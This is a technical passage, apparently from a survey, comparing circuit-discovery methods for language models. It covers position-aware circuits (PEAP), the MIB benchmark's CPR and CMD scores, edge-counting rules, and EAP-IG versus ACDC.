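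On easy school science questions, Mueller and colleagues report that accuracy averaged across layers is 82% for plain dimensions and 70% for SAE features in Gemma-2 2B, and 85% and 74% in Llama-3.1 8B. This result doesn't depend on how many dimensions are counted as equivalent to one feature. But it concerns single variables, and an SAE that does poorly here might still be useful for finding a circuit.

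Logit differences can be compared across circuits made of different units if the prompts and the ablation are the same. Comparing normalized faithfulness also requires a common zero point, which is the logit difference of the empty circuit. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, which falls to 0 when a test ablates every head but only to 2 when it ablates every MLP neuron. A circuit of heads and a circuit of neurons that both reach 3 behave equally well on average, but their normalized faithfulness is 86% and 67% respectively, because their empty circuits have different logit differences. A fair comparison would ablate the same parts of the model for both circuits.

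Comparing the sizes of circuits made of different units requires a rule for converting between them, and any such rule is partly arbitrary. MIB's rule is explicit and the same for every method, which is enough to rank entries in a benchmark. But it gives weaker support to a claim such as "this neuron circuit is half the size of that head circuit", because a rotation that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged could reverse the comparison.

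If every neuron in one circuit belongs to a head or MLP that another circuit keeps whole, the two can be compared without deciding how many neurons count as one head. The neuron circuit is part of the other one, so it can't be larger on any sensible measure. Researchers could arrange this by first finding a circuit of components and then searching for neurons only inside it. If the smaller circuit did just as well on the same test, they would have shown that the task doesn't need all of those components' outputs.

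## Can circuits with token positions be compared with circuits without them?

Splitting a head into neurons gives a circuit smaller units, whereas splitting it by token position gives a copy of the same unit for each token in the prompt. A positional circuit selects these copies separately, while a position-free circuit keeps or drops them all together.

If a prompt has 15 tokens and the task needs an edge only at the second name, a position-free circuit includes that edge at all 15 positions, while a positional circuit includes it only at the second name.

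Of the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues surveyed, three ablated all positions alike, three ablated only specified positions, and the Docstring study did both. It isn't always clear which scheme a published circuit follows. Miller and colleagues list the Greater-Than study among those that treat all positions alike, but *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, by Tal Haklay and colleagues, cites the Greater-Than circuit as one that distinguishes positions.

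### How the graph grows with the prompt

Haklay and colleagues use a positional graph, in which every component has a copy at every position. The edges of the ordinary graph join copies at the same position, because the residual stream at a position contains only what components have written there.

Information moves between positions only inside attention heads, so the graph needs extra attention edges, each with a source position and a destination position. At each position, a head can read from that position and all earlier ones. Each such pair of positions has three attention edges per head: one for the value at the source, one for the key at the source, and one for the query at the destination as the head uses it in the comparison with that key.

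With T tokens, E edges in the position-free graph and A attention heads in the whole model, the total is

edges = T · E + 3A · T(T + 1)/2

GPT-2 small with the Q/K/V split has E = 32,491 and A = 144.

| Tokens in the prompt | Same-position edges | Attention edges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 389,892 | 33,696 | 423,588 |
| 15 | 487,365 | 51,840 | 539,205 |
| 150 | 4,873,650 | 4,892,400 | 9,766,050 |
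| 1,024 | 33,270,784 | 226,713,600 | 259,984,384 |

By this formula, the 593,000 edges given earlier for IOI sentences correspond to prompts of 16 to 17 tokens. For the same task in Llama-3-8B, Haklay and colleagues report an average of 25.7 million edges. Attention edges are a small part of the graph when prompts are short, but their number grows with the square of the prompt's length. In GPT-2 small, they outnumber all other edges once prompts reach 150 tokens.

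### Three sizes for one circuit

Suppose a position-free circuit in GPT-2 small has 500 edges, some of which feed the queries, keys and values of 30 heads, and the prompts have 15 tokens. Suppose also that the task needs each edge at only one position, and three attention edges in each head.

| What the count includes | Edges | Share of its graph |
|---|---|---|
| Position-free edges | 500 | 1.5% |
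| Copies at all positions, and all attention edges of the 30 heads | 18,300 | 3.4% |
| Only the copies and attention edges that the task needs | 590 | 0.11% |

The second row describes the same circuit as the first. It consists of 7,500 copies (15 for each of the 500 connections between components) and 360 attention edges for each head. The figure in the third row is 31 times smaller than the one in the second, even though all three rows describe the same 500 connections.

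Percentages don't solve the problem. The first two rows would have the same percentage if the positional graph left out attention edges, but then a positional circuit couldn't specify where a head gets its information. The percentages also depend on prompt length. Adding ten irrelevant tokens to the start of every prompt would reduce the third row from 0.11% to 0.06% of the graph without changing what the task requires.

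### Effects that cancel between positions

A search can also select different edges under the two schemes. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of an edge at each position, and the position-free version adds these estimates together. In the invented example below, each number is the amount that an edge at one position adds to the logit difference.

| Edge | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Sum |
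|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | +6 | −5 | 0 | +1 |
| C to D | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| E to F | 0 | 0 | +3 | 0 | +3 |

A position-free method limited to two edges selects C to D and E to F. It leaves out A to B, which has the two largest effects in the table. A positional method limited to three edge copies selects A to B at positions 2 and 3, and E to F at position 3.

The sum is correct for a circuit without positions: if the estimates are accurate, ablating the edge from A to B at every position changes the logit difference by only 1. But a circuit without this edge leaves out a strong effect in favour of the right answer and a strong effect against it. It may therefore explain poorly how the model reaches its output, and it could fail on prompts where the two effects are less evenly matched.

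Adding up absolute values would prevent this cancellation, but C to D would still rank above E to F, because its four small effects add up to more than E to F's one larger effect. Haklay and colleagues call this problem importance overestimation.

They measured both problems for IOI in GPT-2 small by ranking the same edges in different ways. Their reference ranking adds up absolute scores over all positions and examples. They measured cancellation by comparing this ranking with one that adds signed scores over positions before taking absolute values, and overestimation by comparing it with one that uses only the largest absolute score at any position. As a control, they applied the same ranking method to different subsets of the data.

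| Edges compared | Changed by cancellation | Control | Changed by overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

The top 1% of a position-free graph this size is about 325 edges, so cancellation replaces roughly 56 of them. Both effects are clearly larger than the variation between samples, but more than four fifths of the top edges stay the same. The comparison also doesn't show which ranking produces the better circuit; that requires a faithfulness test.

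### Schemas for prompts of different lengths

Positional scores are easy to average over examples if every prompt has the same structure. Greater-Than prompts all have 12 tokens with the same roles in the same order, so position 8 always holds the last two digits of the starting year. In most datasets, the structure varies between prompts. According to Haklay and colleagues, earlier automatic methods that could separate positions had only been tried in narrow or highly templated settings.

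Their solution is a schema, which is an ordered list of spans that all the prompts in a dataset share. One of their schemas for IOI divides a sentence into nine spans:

When | Mary | and | John | went | to the store, | John | gave a drink | to

A longer place name would add tokens to the sixth span but wouldn't change the number of spans. The method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), then works as follows:

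1. It scores every edge in each prompt's own token-level graph. For an attention edge, it recomputes the head's output with one query, key or value taken from the altered prompt, then multiplies the change in output by the gradient.
2. It adds up the scores of all token-level edges that join the same two spans, and averages the sums over the prompts.
3. It builds a circuit in the graph of spans, starting from the final output at the last position. At each step, it adds the edge with the highest absolute score among those that lead into the circuit so far. Afterwards it removes nodes with no path from the input.
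4. To test the circuit on a prompt, it expands each selected edge into all the token-level edges it stands for.

A circuit over spans therefore distinguishes between spans but not between positions within a span. Selecting an edge in the span "to the store," keeps four copies, one for each token (including the comma), and their opposite effects can still cancel. If a schema had only one span, all the same-position copies of an edge would be kept or removed together, as in a position-free circuit.

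The spans must also come in the same order in every prompt. Some IOI sentences name Mary first and others name John first, so Haklay and colleagues split the dataset in two and find a separate circuit for each half. One schema could cover both halves, but only by putting the two names in the same span, which would mix their signals.

People can write schemas by hand, but Haklay and colleagues also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write and apply them. The schemas improved when Claude was also given information about which tokens most influenced the model under study, as measured by gradients. On Greater-Than, for example, the schema then separated the last two digits of the starting year, as the human schema did, instead of putting all four digits in one span.

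### Did positional circuits win a fair comparison?

Haklay and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on Greater-Than and IOI, and Llama-3-8B on IOI and WinoBias, a set of sentences for studying gender bias. They used 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to test it. Their only baseline without positions was ordinary edge attribution patching, so the results don't show how PEAP would compare with position-free versions of ACDC, EAP-IG or methods that learn masks.

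Haklay and colleagues mainly measure hard faithfulness, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model predict the same next token. They plot faithfulness against the number of edges and give no table of exact values. In all four combinations of model and task, positional circuits reach high faithfulness with far fewer edges than circuits without positions. On Greater-Than, they describe the difference as "orders-of-magnitude fewer edges" for similar faithfulness. Circuits from the better automatic schemas do about as well as those from human schemas.

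A positional circuit's size here is its average number of token-level edges, because the same circuit over spans expands to more edges in a longer prompt. The paper doesn't explain how it counts the edges of the position-free baseline. The horizontal axis for GPT-2 small extends to 2¹⁷ (131,072) edges, about four times as many as the position-free graph has. This suggests that each baseline edge is counted once per position, but the evidence is weak because several curves share the axis.

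How position-free edges are counted greatly affects what the curves mean. Suppose a Greater-Than circuit has a single path, from the input through the value of one head to the output. A position-free circuit represents this path with two edges. Counting each edge once at each of the 12 positions gives 24 edges, and the 78 attention edges for the value bring the total to 102. A positional circuit might need only three edges: one into the head at the starting year, one attention edge from there to the last word, and one to the output. The positional circuit is then 34 times smaller, although both methods have found the same path.

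The result is more impressive if each of the baseline's edges counts only once. A positional circuit counts each copy of a connection as a separate edge, so one with fewer edges than the baseline would also have fewer connections between components.

Counting every copy is still a reasonable way to measure how much computation a circuit leaves intact, since all the copies are active during the test. But some copies can't affect the result, because the test uses only the prediction after the last token. Edges into the final output, the last layer's MLP and the last layer's queries therefore matter only at the last position. GPT-2 small has 2,041 such edges, or 6% of the position-free graph. A position-free circuit automatically includes their useless copies, but PEAP never does because it starts from the last position.

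The comparison therefore uses the same prompts and the same measure of behaviour for both kinds of circuit, but probably not the same measure of size. It supports the claim that a circuit can do without most components at most positions. To support a claim about fewer connections between components, researchers would need to merge each positional circuit into a position-free one, then measure its size and faithfulness again.

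The results for WinoBias also show that a finer selection doesn't always make a small circuit match the model better. Haklay and colleagues used only prompts on which Llama-3-8B gives the biased, wrong answer. Small circuits often favoured the correct answer instead, so they didn't reproduce the bias they were meant to explain. This was more pronounced when the circuits separated positions. One explanation the researchers suggest is that some components influence both answers.

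### Converting in each direction

You can convert a position-free circuit into a positional one by keeping each selected edge at every position, along with all the attention edges of the heads it feeds. This doesn't change the circuit's behaviour, because it keeps the same signals. But the circuit's size then depends on the prompt's length. A circuit with 500 edges becomes one with 6,000 for a 12-token prompt and 10,000 for a 20-token prompt, not counting attention edges.

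The natural way to convert a circuit with token positions into one without them is to keep every edge that appears at any position. With 15-token prompts, 1,000 same-position edges could merge into as few as 67 edges or as many as 1,000. Attention edges have no equivalent in a graph without positions, so if the original circuit lets a head read only from the second name, the converted circuit loses that restriction.

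Merging can also change what the circuit does. Suppose a positional circuit contains the edge from A to B only at position 2, where it adds 6 to the logit difference. The merged circuit also includes this edge at position 3, where it subtracts 5, so the edge's total contribution falls to 1. The IOI circuit probably contains edges like this, since its faithfulness was lower when Miller and colleagues ignored its positions. In other circuits, merging might restore useful edges that the positional circuit left out.

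A position-free circuit can be spread over all token positions and then merged back without changing it. Merging a positional circuit loses the list of positions, so spreading it again doesn't recover the original. Spreading is the only conversion that preserves behaviour in general, but it makes position-free circuits look large. Merging puts both circuits on the position-free scale, but an evaluation of the merged circuit may no longer test the circuit that the positional method found.

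### What a position-free comparison leaves out

MIB compares circuits without separating token positions. Mueller and colleagues include no term for position in their definition of a circuit or in their weighted edge count, although methods in the benchmark's second track do select positions.

An edge adds the same amount to a circuit's size whether the circuit needs it at one position or at all 15. Under this measure, a method gets no credit for finding where in the prompt an edge matters. A method like PEAP would have to merge its circuits across positions first, which would remove its advantage in size and might also change its faithfulness.

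One could extend the weighted edge count by multiplying each edge's weight by the share of positions at which the circuit keeps that edge. An edge kept at one of 15 positions would then count for a fifteenth of its usual weight. This would put circuits with and without token positions on one scale, but it would treat all positions as equally important, and researchers could make circuits look smaller by using longer prompts. The rule would also need a way to count attention edges.

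Circuits without token positions can also hide differences between conditions. Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't separate positions in their circuits for rare and common words, so the two circuits would look the same if a model used the same edges for both but at different positions. They explicitly exclude specialization by position from their conclusion about phantom specialization.

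## How does a shared benchmark compare node, edge and neuron methods?

Before MIB, researchers usually tested a new circuit discovery method on one or two tasks in one or two models, with a measure of success they chose themselves. Mueller and colleagues built the benchmark to give node, edge and neuron methods the same test. Edge methods scored much higher, but it is hard to tell how much of that lead comes from finding better circuits and how much from the rule for counting edges.

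### What the benchmark fixes

The circuit comparison has four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, MCQA and ARC. In the arithmetic task, the model adds or subtracts numbers of up to two digits. In MCQA, it answers multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, which the prompt states. ARC consists of multiple-choice grade-school science questions, in an easy set and a harder one.

The four main models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark leaves out any model-task pair where the model gets fewer than 75% of the answers right, as Arad and colleagues note. This leaves 11 pairs, counting the two ARC sets separately. GPT-2 small appears only on IOI, while Llama-3.1 8B appears on every task.

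The benchmark also fixes the altered inputs. For IOI, only the second mention of the repeated name changes. If Nick and John go somewhere and Nick then offers someone a nail, the altered sentence has Bob offer the nail. Both candidate names still appear, so ablation removes the information about which one was repeated, but not the names. The benchmark uses counterfactual ablation in every test and measures every circuit's size by its weighted edge count.

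Researchers who enter a method choose which units to score, how to score them, which ablation to use during the search, and how to turn the scores into circuits. They submit either an importance score for every node or edge, or nine circuits, one for each size limit below 100%. The final evaluation uses a private test set, which for IOI contains names and objects that don't occur in the public data.

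### Ten sizes and two areas

A faithfulness score describes one circuit, but most methods can produce a circuit of any size, depending on where the researcher sets the threshold. MIB therefore tests each method at ten size limits, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit at limit k, the two scores are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. CPR (circuit performance ratio) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD (circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues approximate both with the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points by straight lines. Each of the ten values then has a fixed weight, equal to half the distance between its neighbours (or, at either end, half the distance to its only neighbour).

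The last column below gives the CMD of a hypothetical method that recovers nothing up to and including that row's limit and matches the full model exactly at every larger limit.

| Size limit | Edges in GPT-2 small | Weight | CMD if the method fails up to this limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| 0.2% | 64 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| 0.5% | 162 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| 1% | 324 | 0.0075 | 0.014 |
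| 2% | 649 | 0.02 | 0.034 |
| 5% | 1,624 | 0.04 | 0.074 |
| 10% | 3,249 | 0.075 | 0.149 |
| 20% | 6,498 | 0.2 | 0.349 |
| 50% | 16,245 | 0.4 | 0.749 |
| 100% | 32,491 | 0.25 | – |

Circuit sizes from 20% to 100% of the model's edges make up 80% of the range, and sizes below 1% make up about 1%. The faithfulness of a circuit with 50% of the edges therefore counts 800 times as much as that of a circuit with 0.1%.

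At 100%, the circuit is the full model, so its faithfulness is 1 for every method. That point adds 0.25 to every CPR and nothing to any CMD. A method whose circuits recover nothing at any smaller size has a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.749, and MIB's random baseline on GPT-2 small gets 0.25 and 0.75. So half of the model's edges, chosen at random, recover almost none of its preference for the right name. Information flow routes does worse on IOI in Llama-3.1 8B, with a CPR of only 0.09 and a CMD of 0.83, so at some sizes its circuits must prefer the wrong name more strongly than the empty circuit does.

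CMD mostly measures how a method does with large circuits. The best methods score about 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 small, where 0 is perfect, but a method could score 0.034 while failing completely at every size limit up to 2% of the model's edges, or 649 edges. Many published circuits are smaller than that, including the 402-edge ACDC circuit for IOI that Zhang and colleagues tested. If the size axis were logarithmic, so that going from 0.1% to 1% counted as much as going from 10% to 100%, the same method would score 0.50 and the random baseline would score 0.95.

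CPR has no maximum. On IOI in Gemma-2 2B, EAP-IG-inputs (the version of EAP-IG that interpolates between the two input texts) has a CPR of 3.20. Subtracting the full model's contribution of 0.25 leaves an average faithfulness of 3.9 at the other nine size limits, which means these circuits prefer the right name almost four times as strongly as the full model does. A high CPR is therefore evidence that a circuit contains parts of the model that help with the task, not that it faithfully copies the model's behaviour. Mueller and colleagues intend this, and they offer CMD for researchers who want the whole mechanism, including the parts that hurt performance.

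A method's CPR and CMD on the same task usually describe two separate series of circuits, because the edges are chosen differently. For CPR, the circuits keep the edges with the highest scores, so an edge with a large negative score is left out. For CMD, they keep the edges whose scores have the largest absolute values.

### Edge methods against node methods

The table shows part of MIB's results on the public test set. The last column gives the AUROC (area under the ROC curve) for ranking the edges of a small model with a known circuit. All the other columns except CPR give CMD.

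| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Llama, IOI | Llama, MCQA | Llama, ARC easy | CPR, GPT-2, IOI | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | – | – | – | 2.30 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 1.20 | 0.73 |
| EAP, mean ablation in the search | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.85 | 0.71 |
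| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 1.82 | 0.81 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | – | – | – | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Node attribution | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Node attribution, integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

EAP-IG-activations interpolates between stored activations, one layer at a time, which takes longer than interpolating the inputs. Dashes mark methods that needed either more than a week to run or more memory than one graphics processor has.

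Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs is the best method on average. Uniform gradient sampling does about as well on CMD in GPT-2 small, and its CPR is close to 1 because it is trained to preserve the model's behaviour rather than improve on it.

Exact edge patching ablates each edge in turn and measures the effect. It has the best CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small, but on the same task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B its CMD is much worse, at 0.49 against 0.02 for EAP-IG-inputs, which only estimates each edge's effect. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow. They also point out that measuring each edge separately may not predict what happens when many edges are ablated together.

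Patching edges one at a time can miss edges that matter. For example, two edges might each carry a signal of 1 into a head that outputs their sum, capped at 1. Ablating either edge alone changes nothing, so exact patching scores both at 0, even though ablating both would reduce the output to 0. The gradient at the original input is also 0. EAP-IG-inputs instead averages gradients as the whole input moves gradually from the altered version to the original, so both signals rise together from 0 to 1. Their sum reaches the cap halfway, so the gradient for each edge is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, which gives each edge a score of 0.5.

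*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* derives a general expression for such interactions. If two edges into the same component change its input by small amounts Δ₁ and Δ₂, the effect of both together differs from the sum of their separate effects by approximately

Δ₁ᵀ Q Δ₂

where Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the task measure with respect to that input. A method that gives each edge its own fixed score can't represent this term.

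The two node methods do much worse than the gradient-based edge methods that use the same ablation. In GPT-2 small, node attribution with integrated gradients has a CMD of 0.27, against 0.03 for both versions of EAP-IG. Mueller and colleagues think this is likely because including one node adds many edges to the circuit, so node circuits can't be as sparse as edge circuits. Both node methods score single output dimensions, so their results are for neuron circuits.

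### Cost or search?

The counting rule can produce a gap this large by itself. An example is the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand, taken together with the input and all 12 MLPs, which they left running. The circuit has 26 heads: two in layer 0, one each in layers 2, 3, 4 and 6, three in layer 5, two each in layers 7 and 8, four in layer 9, six in layer 10 and three in layer 11.

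| | Outgoing-edge rule | Both-ends rule |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 6,540 | 1,770 |
| Share of the graph | 20.1% | 5.4% |
| Smallest limit it fits | 50% | 10% |
| CMD | 0.35 | 0.07 |

The last row assumes that a method finds exactly this circuit, that the circuit matches the full model at every limit large enough to include it, and that the method finds nothing useful at smaller limits. The search is equally good in both columns, so the difference of 0.28 comes entirely from the counting rule. That is larger than the actual gap of 0.24 between the node and edge versions of integrated gradients in GPT-2 small.

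A real node method would do better than 0.35, because a smaller set of heads would recover part of the behaviour. MIB's node methods can also keep a tenth of a head's dimensions, which counts as keeping a tenth of its edges. But switching to the both-ends rule might not help these methods much. If a neuron circuit keeps a few dimensions of almost every component, it has few edges to dropped components for the rule to remove.

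Other comparisons within MIB show that the search method also affects the CMD. The two node methods use the same units and counting rule, and differ only in how they estimate importance. Integrated gradients gives a lower CMD than simple attribution on ten of the 11 pairs, by 0.10 to 0.13 on IOI and arithmetic. In GPT-2 small, this reduction is almost a third of the gap between simple node attribution and the edge methods.

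Poor scoring can also make an edge method perform as badly as the node methods. In GPT-2 small, EAP has a CMD of 0.03 when it searches with counterfactual ablation, but 0.29 when it searches with mean ablation. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the test itself uses counterfactual ablation. CMD alone therefore can't distinguish an edge method that searched with the wrong ablation from a neuron method that searched with the right one.

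The gap also varies between tasks within one model. In Llama-3.1 8B, the difference between node attribution with integrated gradients and EAP-IG-inputs is 0.18 on IOI, 0.19 on MCQA and 0.56 on the easy science questions, even though the number of outgoing edges per node is the same for all three. The science questions may need neurons from more components, which would make the circuit count as larger under the counting rule. But the node methods' CMD on these questions is 0.67 to 0.69, close to the random baseline's, which looks more like a failure to find the right neurons.

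CPR gives a mixed picture. On most pairs the node methods do badly on it as well, but on MCQA node attribution with integrated gradients has the highest CPR of any method in two models:

| Method | Gemma-2 2B, MCQA | Llama-3.1 8B, MCQA |
|---|---|---|
| Node attribution, integrated gradients | 1.71 | 1.87 |
| Node attribution | 1.47 | 1.69 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.64 | 1.05 |
| EAP | 1.49 | 1.00 |

The private test set gives nearly the same values for the two node methods. Neuron circuits can therefore score well despite the counting rule when the aim is to find parts of the model that help. These circuits may be large, since a faithfulness of about 4 at the 50% limit alone would be enough for a CPR of 1.87. The result is still an exception to Mueller and colleagues' statement that node-level circuits do poorly on both measures.

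### A model whose circuit is known

AUROC scores a ranking of edges against a known answer, without regard to size limits or faithfulness, so it might seem to separate the search from the cost. The model is the six-layer one mentioned earlier, which Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a simplified IOI circuit using the InterpBench recipe. For most InterpBench models, researchers compile a short program with Tracr, then train a new transformer to do the same computation with more natural-looking weights. During training, they swap activations between inputs, requiring that swaps inside the intended circuit change the output as the program predicts and that swaps outside it don't change the output.

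Converting node scores into edge scores accounts for some of the node methods' disadvantage on this model. A simple calculation shows how much it can account for. Suppose a node method ranks the circuit's source nodes above all others and can't tell their edges apart. A correct edge then beats every wrong edge from other sources and ties with every wrong edge from the circuit's own sources. If q is the share of wrong edges that come from the circuit's own sources, and a tie counts as half a win,

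AUROC = 1 − q/2

This equals 0.62, the better node method's score, only if q is 0.76. By the counting formula, the graph has 1,108 edges with the Q/K/V split, and 413 of them (37%) start at the input or in the first layer. To reach about three quarters, the circuit's sources would have to include nearly everything in the first three layers. That is unlikely for a simplified circuit, so even the better node method probably loses score because its search ranks some nodes in the wrong order, as well as through the conversion.

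These results all depend on one small model, and its other AUROC values make it hard to trust small differences. A random ranking should average 0.5, but the random baseline got 0.44. Exact edge patching got 0.28, which is lower than simple node attribution. A method with a good AUROC also doesn't necessarily have a good CMD. Information flow routes ties with EAP-IG-inputs at 0.71, even though its circuits recover far less of the behaviour in the larger models. EAP has a higher AUROC with average activations (0.78) than with counterfactual ones (0.73), but a worse CMD.

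*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* reruns ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG, and both edge and node versions of subnetwork probing on 16 InterpBench-style cases. Its own graph network has a median AUROC of 0.946 (above the 0.902 mentioned earlier), which falls to 0.926 when the network can't pass information between connected edges. A second method, which learns a separate mask for each model, reaches 0.950. Edge rankings can therefore score well above 0.81 on known circuits, though many of these models implement simpler programs than IOI.

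### Later entries

In 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on MIB. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and Arad and colleagues report the best results of each. No team entered a node or neuron method, so the competition added to the comparison among edge methods but did not retest the gap between edges and nodes.

Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods. Their simplest version averages the scores of EAP and both forms of EAP-IG. A second version starts Edge Pruning, which learns a mask, from the EAP-IG-inputs scores, and a hybrid averages all four sets of scores. Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how the edges are chosen. They recomputed the scores on many random resamples of the training data and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. They then reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores and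 chose the best set with integer programming instead of adding edges greedily. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output.

| Entry | CMD, GPT-2, IOI | CMD, Qwen, IOI | CPR, GPT-2, IOI | CPR, Qwen, IOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs (baseline) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Hybrid of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Stable edges and integer programming | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
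| Path scoring | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

The gains in CPR are clear, but the gains in CMD are at most 0.01, which is as much as one complete failure at the 1% limit would add. Differences this small are hard to interpret, especially since the entries ran on the private test set, while the baseline figures in the competition's tables match those Mueller and colleagues published for the public one. The choice of test set can matter. For EAP on the easy science questions in Llama-3.1 8B, CMD is 0.11 on the public set and 0.20 on the private set, although each has 1,188 questions.

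The results of Nikankin and colleagues also show how little the choice of edges affects CMD when the scores stay the same. On eight of the nine pairs they entered, their CMD is within 0.01 of that of EAP-IG-inputs. The exception is MCQA in Llama-3.1 8B, where it rises from 0.14 to 0.45. (The test set for that task has only 50 questions.)

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that RelP, the one-pass gradient method used to find its 200-neuron circuits, is the best attribution method on MIB. RelP estimates each unit's importance but doesn't determine which kind of unit a circuit is made of, so this result doesn't show which granularity works best.

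The same paper identifies a flaw in EAP-IG-inputs. Both EAP-IG-inputs and an older method called conductance move the input in small steps. Conductance multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the component's output during that step, then adds up the results. EAP-IG-inputs averages the gradients and multiplies that average by the total change in output. For example, if a component's output rises by 3 and then by 1 while the gradient is 2 and then 0, conductance gives 2 · 3 + 0 · 1 = 6, and EAP-IG-inputs gives 1 · 4 = 4. The two methods agree if the output changes by the same amount at each step. EAP-IG-inputs, which had the best average in MIB's original results, is therefore an approximation that researchers could probably improve.

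The leaderboard is still open to new entries. It shows a plain average over tasks and models, and a second average in which each score first passes through a sigmoid function so that no single column dominates. For CMD, the sigmoid maps a perfect method to 0.50 and a useless one to 0.68. The edge version of integrated gradients goes from 0.03 to 0.51 and the node version from 0.27 to 0.57, so a reader who sees only the sigmoid average could easily underestimate the gap between them.

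### Why EAP-IG can win on MIB and fail elsewhere

Bayat Makou and colleagues rate EAP-IG much less favorably. They compared it with ACDC at the same circuit sizes before choosing ACDC for their study of copying in Pythia models. In the models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits recovered 79% to 99%. The researchers attribute this gap to EAP-IG ranking each edge separately and keeping the highest-ranked ones, which can leave edges that don't connect into a working circuit.

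The two studies don't directly contradict each other. MIB doesn't include ACDC as a baseline or Pythia as a model, so the studies have only EAP-IG in common.

The range of circuit sizes is part of the explanation. The ACDC circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues used to set their thresholds contain 4.3%, 9.4% and 2.6% of the edges in the three larger models. A method that recovered nothing at MIB's size limits up to 5% and everything at limits of 10% and above would still have a CMD of only 0.07. That is better than the 0.14 that EAP-IG-inputs gets on MCQA in Llama-3.1 8B, so a failure at these sizes could barely affect some of MIB's results.

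Some CMD scores are low enough to rule out a complete failure at the 5% limit. On IOI in Llama-3.1 8B, EAP-IG-inputs has a CMD of 0.01, and such a failure alone would add 0.04, so the circuit at that limit must have a faithfulness of at least about 0.6. But 5% of this model's graph is about 80,000 edges, roughly as many as in the entire graph of Pythia-1.4B. The ACDC circuit for Pythia-1.4B has 2,097 edges. The two circuits are similar percentages of their models' graphs, but the Llama circuit has almost 40 times as many edges.

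The measures differ too. MIB's logit difference compares only two answers, but accuracy on the copying task requires the right word to have a higher logit than every other word in the vocabulary. Suppose the full model gives the right answer a logit of 15 and the alternative 11, with everything else below 10, while a circuit gives them 8 and 4 and gives an unrelated word 9. The logit difference is 4 in both cases, so the circuit has a faithfulness of 1, yet its top prediction is the unrelated word and its accuracy on this prompt is 0.

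The copying task may also be unusually hard for a method that ranks edges one by one. The problem in the earlier example with two interchangeable edges gets worse with more of them. If ten edges carry the same signal into a head that needs only one, EAP-IG-inputs splits the credit and scores each 0.1, while the edge that carries the head's output onwards gets the full 1. A small circuit then includes the outgoing edge but can leave out all ten incoming ones, because any unrelated edge with a score of 0.2 ranks above them. Without them, the head receives nothing from the original prompt, and the circuit fails.

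ACDC handles this case well because it tests each edge in the circuit that remains after earlier deletions. It removes nine of the ten edges without any effect and keeps the last one, which is now essential. Bayat Makou and colleagues give some evidence that copying in Pythia works like this. Their repeated ACDC runs kept different edges that did the same job, as one would expect if many connections are interchangeable.

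The comparison also favored ACDC because EAP-IG had to match its circuit size. Bayat Makou and colleagues picked ACDC's thresholds for a good balance between size and closeness to the full model, then gave EAP-IG the same number of edges. This fairly tests which method is better at that size, but it doesn't show how many more edges EAP-IG would have needed to match ACDC. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the EAP-IG circuit that Zhang and colleagues tested has 16 times as many edges as their ACDC circuit and about the same faithfulness under counterfactual ablation. The EAP-IG circuit's 6,498 edges are exactly 20% of the graph, so the size was probably a preset limit, and a smaller circuit might have done as well.

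For someone who wants a circuit of a few hundred or a few thousand edges, the comparison at matched sizes is more informative than a CMD, although it covers only one task and one family of models. It also doesn't show whether the EAP-IG scores are bad or only the way of choosing edges from them. Mueller and colleagues describe an alternative that would help to answer this, in which the circuit is built backwards from the final output, as in PEAP. In the example with ten interchangeable edges, this procedure would take the head's outgoing edge first and could then add one of the incoming ones, because unrelated edges that don't lead into the circuit would no longer be candidates. Mueller and colleagues found that, among their baselines, only information flow routes needed this procedure to do well, but they judged that by scores that give small circuits very little weight.

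## Can circuit sizes reported in different papers be compared?

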